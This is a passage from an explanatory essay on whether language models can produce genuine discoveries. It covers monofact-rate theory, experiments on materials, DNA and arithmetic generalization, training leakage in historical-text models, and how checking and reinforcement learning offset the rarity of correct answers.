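expected share of outputs that are discoveries ≤ β (μ + ε + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

Here μ is the monofact rate, ε is the calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1, N is the number of training statements, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The probability that a model's output lands on the frontier is at most the missing mass plus the amount its calibration error adds, and at most a share β of the outputs that land there are true. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the missing mass from a finite sample.

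If β = 0.2, the monofact rate is 0.05 and the calibration error is 0.02, the ceiling without the finite-sample term is 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.014, so at most 1.4% of outputs are discoveries. With 10,000 training statements and δ = 0.05, the finite-sample term is 0.035, which raises the ceiling to 2.1%. With a million statements, the term hardly matters.

The floor is

expected share of outputs that are discoveries ≥ α (1 − ρ) (μ − ε − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N))

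where m describes how rare truth is outside the frontier: true statements are at most e^(−m) times as numerous as arbitrary ones. If α is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5, and the last two terms are negligible, the floor in the same example is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.075% of outputs. That is about a nineteenth of the ceiling. With fewer than about 32,000 training statements the floor drops below zero and guarantees nothing.

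Both bounds also rely on the assumptions that each training document contains one true statement and that the model never gives a frontier statement exactly the same probability as one it has seen.

Calibration error lowers the floor but raises the ceiling, because a badly calibrated model may produce unseen statements far more often than its source would. When the error is large, the ceiling rises to β and no longer depends on the monofact rate. This limits how far the theorem applies to current systems. Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies of its source, but reinforcement learning rewards good outputs however rare they are in text, and a prompt that asks for something new moves any model away from those frequencies. The theorem describes a model that generates statements without a prompt, so a ceiling of 1.4% does not carry over to a reasoning model asked for a new alloy.

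The bounds also concern the average output. A model that makes a discovery in 1.4% of its outputs has about a 76% chance of making at least one in a hundred independent attempts, although someone still has to recognise the discovery.

### Training on materials and DNA

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues adapted two models with public weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, to two scientific tasks.

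In the materials task, a model proposes a chemical formula that meets stated conditions. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Neither model's knowledge extends past August 2024. The researchers measured rarity by *chemical system*, the set of elements in a material, so water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system. A monofact was a system that occurred once in the training set.

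In the DNA task, a model receives a sequence of 200 letters and proposes an edit that would change the sequence's regulatory activity (how strongly it switches a gene on) by given amounts in three kinds of human cell. A monofact was a sequence that shared no more than 150 letters with any other in the training set. The researchers chose the test examples at random from a data set published in October 2024.

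For each task they built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The models first learned to give answers directly, from three separate sets of 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for DNA. They then trained on 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had been given the correct answers. In one published example, Claude already has the formula but tries several assignments of electric charge that fail to balance before it finds one that does.

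A discovery meant exact recovery of the recorded answer, either in a single attempt or in any of sixteen. The discovery rate rose with the monofact rate in both tasks, for both models, after both training stages, and with one attempt as well as sixteen. For gpt-oss-20b on materials, with sixteen attempts per problem, the rates were these:

| Monofact rate of the training set | Discovery rate with the full prompt (%) | Discovery rate without the crystal structure (%) |
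|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 27.8 | 20.6 |

The gain from one end to the other is 6.5 points with the full prompt (standard error 1.1) and 6.7 points without the structure (standard error 1.8). If the model had the same chance on every problem, a 21.3% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts would mean about 1.5% per attempt, and 27.8% would mean about 2.0%.

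The effect is moderate. Raising the share of monofacts in the training set from zero to half adds 1.2 points, and raising it from half to all adds 5.3. The model also found a fifth of the materials after training on a set with no monofacts. One likely reason is that it had already been pretrained on a huge body of text, whose monofact rate the researchers neither controlled nor knew. They call for work on how monofacts from different stages of training interact.

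### What counted as a discovery

The materials prompt contains much of the answer. It names the elements, the family of the material, its approximate stability and its electronic character. It also includes the target material's crystal structure, with the positions of all the atoms but not their identities. The model still has to work out how many atoms of each element there are. When the researchers removed everything but the list of elements, the best-trained gpt-oss-20b fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. When they added half of Claude's reasoning, it rose to 56.4%, and when they added all of it, to 97.3%.

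The DNA task is even narrower. In the published example, the answer is to change the letter at position 100 from G to C, and a 200-letter sequence allows only 600 single-letter changes.

These are simple new combinations. The elements, the crystal families and the four DNA letters are all familiar, and the target is a specific entry that chemists or biologists have already recorded in a database. Of 1,000 test materials that the researchers examined, 72.3% belonged to chemical systems absent from the training data. But neither task requires a new concept, so the results cannot show how monofacts would affect the ability to form one.

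The scoring is also strict because a different formula that met the conditions counted as a false statement, even though the material might exist. The reported rates therefore probably understate how often the models proposed something real and overstate how often they proposed something false.

### Reasoning effort, repetition and diversity

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran the same trained gpt-oss-20b models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Models at every monofact rate found more materials with higher effort, but those trained on more monofacts still found more than those trained on fewer.

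Variety alone does not seem to explain the upward trend. A set of 4,000 materials in which every chemical system occurs once covers 4,000 systems, while a set with no monofacts covers at most 2,000, so the models might have benefited from seeing more systems. To test this, the researchers showed the model its second-stage training set three or five times instead of once. This kept the variety the same but left no monofacts, because every system now appeared at least three times. The upward trend disappeared, although it should have survived if variety explained it. At high monofact rates, the model that saw its data once did better than the models that saw it repeatedly.

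This does not rule out diversity as an alternative explanation, although the researchers say it does. Repetition turns monofacts into repeated facts, but it also encourages a model to memorise its examples, and the calibration error rose with the monofact rate after three or five passes, having stayed flat after one. Memorisation could cancel the benefit of variety just as well as the benefit of monofacts. A cleaner test would compare training sets that cover the same number of systems but differ in how many of them occur once. In the paper's toy example, two iron oxides and two silicon oxides contain no monofacts, while one iron oxide and three silicon oxides cover the same two systems with a monofact rate of 25%. Nobody has yet run that comparison at scale.

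The last experiment tested whether monofacts in one science help in another. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on 4,000 materials examples, all monofacts, together with 4,000 DNA examples whose monofact rate they varied. Discovery of materials generally rose with the monofact rate of the DNA data, though not at every step, and at the highest rate it was slightly better than with materials data alone. A model trained only on DNA data did much worse on materials, and its monofact rate made no difference. What the models learned from once-seen data was therefore mostly useful within the same science. These results give little support to the hope that a general ability to make discoveries will emerge from enough varied data, at least at this scale.

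### Where the extra discoveries came from

The theory suggests one way monofacts could lead to discoveries. More monofacts imply a larger missing mass, so a calibrated model produces more unseen statements, some of them true. It should also produce more false statements.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found this pattern on materials held out from the 2024 copy of the database. As the monofact rate rose, the model produced more unseen formulas, and both discoveries and false formulas became more common. The headline results come from the 2025 materials, where 98% to 99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate. That share could hardly increase, and the discovery rate rose instead because more of the unseen output was correct.

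By the definitions above, the share of outputs that are discoveries equals the unseen share times 1 − ρ times γ. The unseen share did not change on the 2025 materials, and the researchers estimate that ρ did not either, so the increase in discoveries appears to come from γ. That would mean the models became better at choosing among plausible candidates, which the monofact rate does not predict. The theorems only require γ to stay between α and β. The researchers also note that their ceiling applies to the distribution that generated the training data, and that the 2025 materials come from a noticeably different one. Their main experimental finding is therefore good evidence that once-seen data helped, but weak evidence for the theorems' explanation of why.

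The finding matters for the sceptical argument whichever explanation is right. Step 3 of that argument extends the frequency curve down to a count of zero. In these experiments the test materials never appeared in the adaptation data, yet the model's success on them varied by 6.5 points depending on what else was in the data. The difficulty of an unseen item therefore cannot be read off the curve from its count alone. This is compatible with the frequency effect, because a model may recall each once-seen material poorly and still learn from thousands of them how elements tend to combine.

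The theorems are less informative about how far such a model could go. A forecast of discoveries depends directly on their central quantities, α and β, and doubling β doubles the ceiling on discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that these quantities are hard to estimate.

### Innovation and hallucination

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask how often an innovative model must hallucinate, meaning produce false statements. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but they don't assume the model is calibrated.

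Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. If the model gives some probability to an unseen statement, that statement is true with probability at most K/U, so the model hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U. The amount of hallucination also follows:

false share of outputs ≥ unseen share of outputs × (1 − K/(δU))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that there is one true statement for every million unseen ones. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of a model's unseen output is false. A bigger training set does not help, and neither does giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava conclude that, within this framework, the only way to avoid hallucination entirely is never to innovate.

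Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models, which are simple models that predict each word from the few before it. In one test the models trained on invented personal records, and every record they produced that was not in the training data was false. In another they trained on 2,350 short customer reviews, and a human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated texts that were not in the training data closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. These results are weak evidence about large language models, because the new text that n-gram models produce is mostly incoherent, and the judges checked whether a text looked like a review rather than whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

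The two papers use nearly the same mathematics, although one treats unseen output as the source of discovery and the other as the source of error. If no unseen statement is more than 20% likely to be true, Das and Srivastava's argument implies that at least 80% of the unseen output is expected to be false, or at least four false statements per discovery. The exchange rate of Uzunoglu and colleagues gives the same figure at β = 0.2. The gap between four and a million comes entirely from different assumptions about how well existing knowledge separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. It hardly separates them for birthdays, but it clearly does for chemical formulas, since gpt-oss-20b could not have found a fifth of the new materials by guessing blindly.

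Both results also imply that making models more cautious can reduce their discoveries. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that false statements rose roughly in line with the monofact rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, halved false statements in some cases but made the model less calibrated. If the extra weight works by steering a model back towards facts it has already seen, it presumably reduces discoveries too. Das and Srivastava see hallucination as what innovation produces when nobody checks the output. They expect that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce false statements without stopping a model from producing new statements.

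## New combinations and new concepts in controlled experiments

In the experiments on materials and DNA, the researchers controlled only the last stage of training. Testing whether a model can go beyond its training data requires knowing everything in that data and confirming that the target is missing. Researchers have tried to do this by training models on two skills separately and testing them on problems that need both, by leaving a number out of arithmetic training data, and by training models only on text from before a chosen year. Small models combine skills in some settings but not in others. Fewer experiments test for new concepts, and most of those measure something slightly different from the ability to form one.

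### Why common parts make unseen problems

Suppose mathematicians use 1,000 standard techniques and textbooks explain each one thousands of times. There are 499,500 ways to choose two techniques, about 166 million ways to choose three, and about 8 trillion ways to choose five. Even a training text of 30 trillion tokens has fewer than four tokens for each set of five, so it must leave out nearly all of them. Most sets would be useless, but if one in a million solves some problem, the text is missing about 8 million solutions that use only common techniques.

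One of Howard's readers supposed that people usually solve hard problems by combining three to five ideas. If so, many discoveries would be new combinations of existing ideas. A model could reach them only if it had learned techniques in a form that lets it use several together, and researchers can test whether it has.

### Two skills at once

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 templates, each built around one method, for generating mathematics problems. They paired training problems with test problems left out of training for each kind of creativity in a classification by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.

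| Kind of generalization | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles inside an octagon | Count the rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the real roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that a small supply of letters allows | Count the words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters |

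The compositional example shows why two mastered skills may not be enough. The test polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. A model that only applied its two skills in turn would find the real roots of each polynomial, 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second. Because these don't match, it would wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To get the right answer, it has to treat the factors of a polynomial as it would the divisors of a number.

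The transformative example can be solved by counting all the words and subtracting the exceptions, which is a standard method. Three letters make 3ⁿ words of length n, and the limited supply of letters rules out only the three words that repeat a single letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. The model instead learns from the training problems to go through cases one by one. By the definitions above, none of the three kinds of problem requires a new concept. Even a transformative problem is a new combination, because it joins a familiar kind of problem to a known method that the training never paired with it.

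The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems per experiment. The model did best at exploratory generalization. In one family of logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points on new puzzles of the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

Combining skills went much worse. After training, the model often scored above 69% on each skill alone. If a problem needs two such skills and nothing else, a model that can combine them freely should solve it about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). In almost every setting, scores on the combined problems rose by only about six points or less. Training on divisors and polynomial roots did not help at all with the problem described above. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains mostly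 shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because some of the test problems were simple enough for the old method. In another, which asked for the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards. Training had made the conventional method more common in the model's experience, and the model then used it where it did not work, so the researchers had essentially created a frequency effect.

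Three months later, an overlapping team got a very different result for combinations. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model (4 billion parameters) to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that paired complications that had appeared only separately in training, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before training. It still scored near zero on transformative problems, such as those with starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

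Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how the skills fit together. A programmer can put the code for gravity next to the code for a moving container, whereas the polynomial problem requires an idea about how one skill relates to the other. This is plausible, but the second experiment also used a newer model and six times as many training problems, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the cause.

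They also tested larger models on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, based on an old computer game, so that no model could have seen a program in it. Of four models, only GPT-5 had any real success on the medium puzzles, and none solved the hard ones. The 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each problem in one family of these puzzles, but staged reinforcement learning raised its score on that family to 100%.

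The failures in OMEGA also depend on what a model has practised. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 worked solutions each, one set with varied strategies and the other with similar ones. After identical reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% of 500 held-out problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 39.4% for the other model. This is evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show that separately learned skills combine, because the reinforcement learning included problems of the same combined and transformed kinds as the test.

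### Leaving zero out of arithmetic

New concepts are more difficult to test, because it is hard to be sure that one was absent from a model's training data. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) uses zero as its test concept. The Babylonians used a mark to tell 3,601 from 61 in their base-60 notation, but they did not treat it as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero some 2,400 years later, in 628.

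The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept, because the learner would first have to state it as a hypothesis using existing concepts that are too weak to express it. The psychologist Susan Carey proposes that words offer a way around this. A child can recite "five" before knowing what it means, and the word then serves as a placeholder whose meaning the child learns through experience. Zeng and colleagues asked whether reading ordinary English helps a language model in a similar way.

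They trained a model with GPT-2's design and size (124 million parameters) on web text without mathematics. Before training, they turned numbers into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", and dropped documents that still contained symbols such as + or =. This left 45% of the documents. They then trained the model on 10,000 sums of two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero never appeared as a number in these sums, only as the last digit of answers such as 10, so the model had seen the symbol used roughly as the Babylonians used theirs.

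The test consisted of sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. Over 50,000 training steps, the model became accurate on new sums without zero but did not improve on sums involving zero. Models previously trained on unfiltered text, or on no text, failed in the same way.

When the researchers mixed 64 sums containing zero into the 10,000, the model pretrained on filtered English solved more than 60% of the test. With 1,024, it solved more than 90%. Pretraining on English reduced the number of examples needed to reach the same score by an average of 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%), compared with a model of the same size that had no pretraining. This fits Carey's idea if it is taken as an account of how language speeds up learning once someone supplies examples. It is not evidence that language helps a model invent zero, because no model did that.

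Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other digits left out in turn. The model handled omitted digits in the middle of the range best, and accuracy fell towards both ends. The two hardest digits were zero and nine, or zero and seven in base 8, so the results don't clearly support the researchers' introduction of zero as a special case. They suggest that the model interpolates, because its internal representation of an omitted 4 resembles those of more other digits than its representation of an omitted 0 or 9 does.

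Nine is not a new kind of number, so at least part of the difficulty comes from its position at the edge of the range. This resembles Howard's picture of a fitted curve that becomes inaccurate beyond its data points, but it has little to do with inventing concepts.

Zero was also probably not a new concept for these models. The filter removed only symbols, so the English text almost certainly still contained "nothing" and probably "zero". The researchers also tested two open models with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, using unfamiliar symbols for every digit and sign. Both had seen plenty of ordinary arithmetic in pretraining, including zero, but they did not connect zero with its new symbol and failed on it. A model can therefore have the concept and still fail this test, which may be what happened with the smaller models.

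All the models also had to answer without writing intermediate steps. Zeng and colleagues list reasoning and larger scale among the things still to try. Their result is weak evidence that language models cannot invent axioms, but it does show that these models do not automatically acquire even an easy extension of arithmetic.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can filter a symbol out of training data, but they can't remove every trace of relativity from the modern web. Training only on text from before the idea existed avoids that problem. It would also allow the "Einstein test" for AGI, associated with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, of whether a system given only the physics known before Einstein could arrive at relativity.

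*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, built from English text published between 1700 and 1913, and compares it with other models of this kind. The table gives three of them and a small modern model. The school science scores are for the versions with only pretraining, and guessing would give about 25%. The last column is the share of historical events before the cutoff that the version trained to follow instructions described and dated correctly.

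| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier school science (%) | Harder school science (%) | Past events recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | not tested |

Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. GPT-1900 could in principle try to derive both, and TypewriterLM could try to derive general relativity. Talkie-1930 is unsuitable for both because its training text comes from a period when they were widely discussed. Luo and colleagues mention this Einstein test as one reason to build such models, but they did not run it. The results would tell us little because the models are so weak. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure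 to derive relativity would not be evidence about whether language models can form new concepts.

The weakness comes mainly from a shortage of old text. TypewriterLM's training collection has 54 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the 30 trillion that LeCun gives for modern models, and almost 98% of it comes from one library's digitised books. The tests also exaggerate the weakness somewhat because they use modern English. When the researchers rewrote a test of everyday common sense in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

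The other problem is leakage, where text written after the cutoff gets into the training data. Talkie-1930 correctly named the US president of 1936. TypewriterLM produced facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to library records that date a journal's volumes by when the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as older than 1913.

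Training a model to follow instructions can also leak modern knowledge, since developers usually use answers written by present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues avoided this by accepting only answers made from words in an old source document, plus a short list of function words. Under their strict standard, the resulting model recalled only about one of 1,168 later events. That is a good result for a historian studying the language of the period, but it is less reassuring for an Einstein test, because a single stray physics textbook could supply the answer and a quiz about famous events would not detect it.

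These models are also better at recognising their period than at writing in it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie-1930 led the open models in the probability it gave to authentic answers. When models had to write their own answers, as they would to make a discovery, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones.

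### Recall that looks like discovery

Leakage matters because a model that has read the answer can appear to have worked it out. A small test in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, one of the models from the materials experiments, pairs of rival scientific explanations. It had to pick the one that was a reinterpretation, meaning an account that makes the same predictions with less structure. Three pairs came from history:

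- dark energy or grey dust, as the reason why distant supernovae look faint
- relativity or Lorentz's aether
- quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together

The researchers made up two more pairs as controls.

The model saw three versions of each pair. One had the real names, one replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and one removed both the names and the statistics. The model made each choice 12 times, in random order.

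| Episode | Real names (%) | Names replaced (%) | Names replaced, no statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Relativity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two made-up controls | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five | 87 | 48 | 53 |

Chance is 50%, so the model did well with real names and no better than chance without them. The exception was relativity, which it always recognised because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. On the other four episodes, the model got 35% and 42% of the anonymous choices right, which is somewhat worse than chance. Including relativity raised the overall average to about half.

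The researchers conclude that the model seemed to be recalling answers on these episodes, not judging them. The made-up controls complicate this conclusion, because no history book records which explanation won, but the model still got 83% of them right when they had ordinary names. Names convey meaning as well as prompting recall, and a physicist might also struggle if every term were replaced. The drop from 87% to 48% therefore mixes lost recall with lost meaning. With five episodes and one model, the test cannot separate the two effects, and the researchers claim nothing beyond these cases.

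Even so, a model's fluent explanation of why Einstein was right to drop the aether is no evidence that the model could have made that step on its own. Renaming the variables may not make a test fair either, since a famous equation is recognisable from its shape.

Choosing between two finished explanations is also easier than producing one. In a separate check, the researchers hid the term 0.4 sin 3x in simulated data and had a model propose terms to explain the data. It proposed sin πx, sin 2πx and sin 3.7x, but never sin 3x. Their filter still accepted two to five of its eight proposals in each run, so a close but incorrect term could be mistaken for a discovery.

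### From small models to frontier ones

Researchers can be sure of the full training data only for models they train themselves, and the models with the best-known data in these experiments have between 800,000 and 13 billion parameters. Successes at that size carry over to frontier models better than failures do. If a model with 4 billion parameters can merge two simulation skills that it learned separately, then neither text prediction nor reinforcement learning rules out new combinations, and a larger model with similar training should be able to do at least as much. A failure shows only that the model's size and training were not enough.

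A failure becomes more informative if it persists as models grow. In the zero experiment it persisted from 800,000 parameters to about a billion, still tiny by current standards. On transformative problems, the evidence comes mainly from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show a trend. Sun and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from early 2025 on OMEGA, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. Accuracy fell towards zero as problems of the same type grew more complex. For one type, 32 attempts produced no correct answer at the highest level, although a program could solve an example by tracking only 36 cases. This shows a weakness in carrying out long procedures. Nobody outside the companies knows what those models were trained on, so the result doesn't measure how well they handle novelty.

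The study of how models store facts found that larger models learn from fewer examples. Needing ten examples instead of a hundred means a model learns faster, but it would have to need none to invent something, and no experiment has yet shown whether the number falls to zero as models grow.

A historical model of frontier size would be the most direct test, but there is not enough old text to train one. Even Talkie-1930 was trained on only 260 billion tokens, less than 1% of LeCun's figure. Leaks are also harder to avoid in more capable models. Luo and colleagues found leaked facts mainly in the two largest historical models, which were also the best at recalling the events they were supposed to know.

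## How reinforcement learning and search with checking offset rarity

Most of the experiments so far scored a model on one answer or a few dozen. If someone can check the answers, the model can fail thousands of times, as long as one attempt works and the checker recognises it. This is the strongest technical reply to the sceptical argument.

### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, described the principle in a 2026 talk on AI and creativity. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divides discovery into three steps: generating varied candidates, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He sees the same pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

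Sutton then made a claim he called "new and possibly controversial". According to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), he argued that generative AI that learns by imitating examples, a category in which he includes every large language model, cannot make genuinely new discoveries. The Decoder reports his reason, which is that such models produce variation but cannot evaluate it. A good new idea may appear among the outputs, but if nothing recognises its value it "flickers away and is lost".

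He exempts systems that include a test, such as AlphaGo, which learned from winning and losing games of Go; AlphaProof, whose mathematical steps a program can verify; and Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes programs and runs them.

According to the Context, Sutton's own examples undercut his verdict on language models, most clearly Claude Code, which is a language model with tools attached. Developers also build evaluation into the models themselves. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining as a "guess-and-check procedure", in which the model makes guesses, a reward function scores them, and training gives more weight to those that scored well.

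Sutton is right about a model that has had only pretraining, but hardly anyone now uses such a model for research. A weaker form of his point applies to a reasoning model that has nothing to test its answer against. That model has benefited from many past evaluations but gets none on the current problem. When an agent finds a solution, its parameters also stay the same unless developers later train on that solution, which is why Sutton wants systems that keep learning.

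### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in one try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one right answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering correctly on each try, 5,000 independent tries will include at least one right answer 99.3% of the time. A perfect checker would find it, so the user would see a system that almost always succeeds, although 99.9% of the model's tries are wrong.

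An imperfect checker changes this a great deal. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

If the chance p of a right answer on each try is 1 in 1,000, a thousand tries contain on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers will accept about ten of them, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

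| Chance that one try is right | Tries needed for a 95% chance of a right answer | Share of accepted answers that are right, if the checker accepts 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.01% |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0% |

The checker therefore has to be more reliable the rarer the right answer is. For half of the accepted answers to be right, f must be about as small as p, so an answer that comes once in a million tries needs a checker that accepts about one wrong answer in a million. Proof assistants can come close to that, which helps explain why mathematics produced so many of the AI results of 2026. Human reviewers and other language models are far less reliable. Checking twice would cut f from 1% to 0.01% if the two checks erred independently, but an argument that fooled a reviewer once will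 probably fool the reviewer again.

Rejecting right answers does less harm. A checker that wrongly rejects half of them only doubles the number of tries.

The cost of finding a rare answer also depends on the price of checking. If a try costs one cent and checking is free, a 1-in-1,000 answer costs about $10 on average and a 1-in-a-million answer about $10,000. If each check takes a specialist an hour at $100, those averages rise to about $100,000 and $100 million, and laboratory experiments can cost far more. When checking is cheap and reliable, someone can choose to pay for enough tries to overcome rarity. Otherwise, users still get wrong answers, and more of them as problems get rarer.

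The shift ciphers from earlier are a favourable case, because anyone can check a decoded message by encoding it again and comparing the result with the original ciphertext. If GPT-4 were right 2% of the time on a rare shift, it would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, compared with 5 tries on a shift it decodes half the time. This assumes every message has the same 2% chance, which is doubtful, since GPT-4 might replace an unusual sentence with the same ordinary one in nearly every try.

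Reinforcement learning and search with checking are less useful for rare facts. For example, the only way to test a guess about a village bakery's opening hours is to find out the hours, which makes the guess unnecessary.

Checking partway through an attempt reduces the number of tries needed far more than checking only at the end. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It would then produce a complete proof about once in ten billion tries. If each step could be confirmed as correct before the model went on, it would need about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. In practice the reduction is smaller, since a proof assistant can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads toward a complete proof. Search programs also need an estimate of which partial attempts are promising, and a model has to learn how to make that estimate.

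The last row of the table shows the limit of the whole approach. A language model rarely gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but many developers sample only from the most probable tokens, which gives all other tokens zero probability. Long answers can also be out of reach in practice. A model that gave 90% probability to every token of a particular 1,000-token answer would produce that exact text about twice in 10⁴⁶ tries. Other wordings might also be right, but if the answer depends on an unlikely idea at several points, the combined probability of all correct wordings may still be far too small for sampling to be likely to find one.

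### How reinforcement learning keeps what it finds

Retrying starts from scratch on each new problem, but reinforcement learning makes a lasting change to the model's parameters so that outputs like the rewarded one become more probable.

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a weight:

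weight = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives 16 answers, and the only right one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The right answer gets a weight of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and slightly lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits Davis and Recht with the general result that no method of this family can make progress if the starting model cannot produce a correct answer.

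If p is 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 answers has about a 1.6% chance of containing at least one correct answer. Training on 100,000 questions of that difficulty would produce about 1,600 groups from which the model can learn. The developer still pays for the failed tries, but only once.

Tsilivis and colleagues worked out how this amplification can remove a frequency effect. In their main task, a model must multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. Learning to produce the answer in one step is extremely hard for neural networks, but multiplying the numbers one at a time is easy. Some training examples included all the running products, and the rest gave only the final answer.

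When 25% of the examples were long, a small model still did no better than guessing after 50,000 pretraining steps with 256 examples each. It had learned the long method, though, and used it correctly about a quarter of the time when the researchers sampled its answers, guessing the rest of the time. When they had it always pick the most probable next token, it always gave the short answer, as happened whenever less than a third of the examples were long.

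The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose to 100% almost at once, provided that pretraining had gone on long enough. Long answers were always right and short ones were right half the time, so rewarding right answers favoured the long method. For a simplified model, the researchers proved that the share of long answers p grows each round to

2p / (1 + p)

which doubles the odds of a long answer. A method that appears in 1% of examples passes one third after 6 rounds, and a method that appears in one example in a million passes it after 19. Each round needs enough samples to contain some long answers, so the first rounds would be very expensive in the second case.

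A similar model's accuracy on multiplying five-digit numbers rose from about 0% to 100%. The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B, an open language model, on school mathematics problems of which only 5% came with worked reasoning. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched the accuracy of a version that had seen reasoning for every problem, then surpassed it.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make up for rarity in the training data, at least for methods. The theory assumes that correct demonstrations exist, however rare, which the researchers consider a natural way to view text from the internet. It doesn't cover methods that nobody has written down. Reinforcement learning doesn't help with rare facts either, because a trainer who can reward the right answer already knows it and could add it to the training data.

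### What pretraining has to supply

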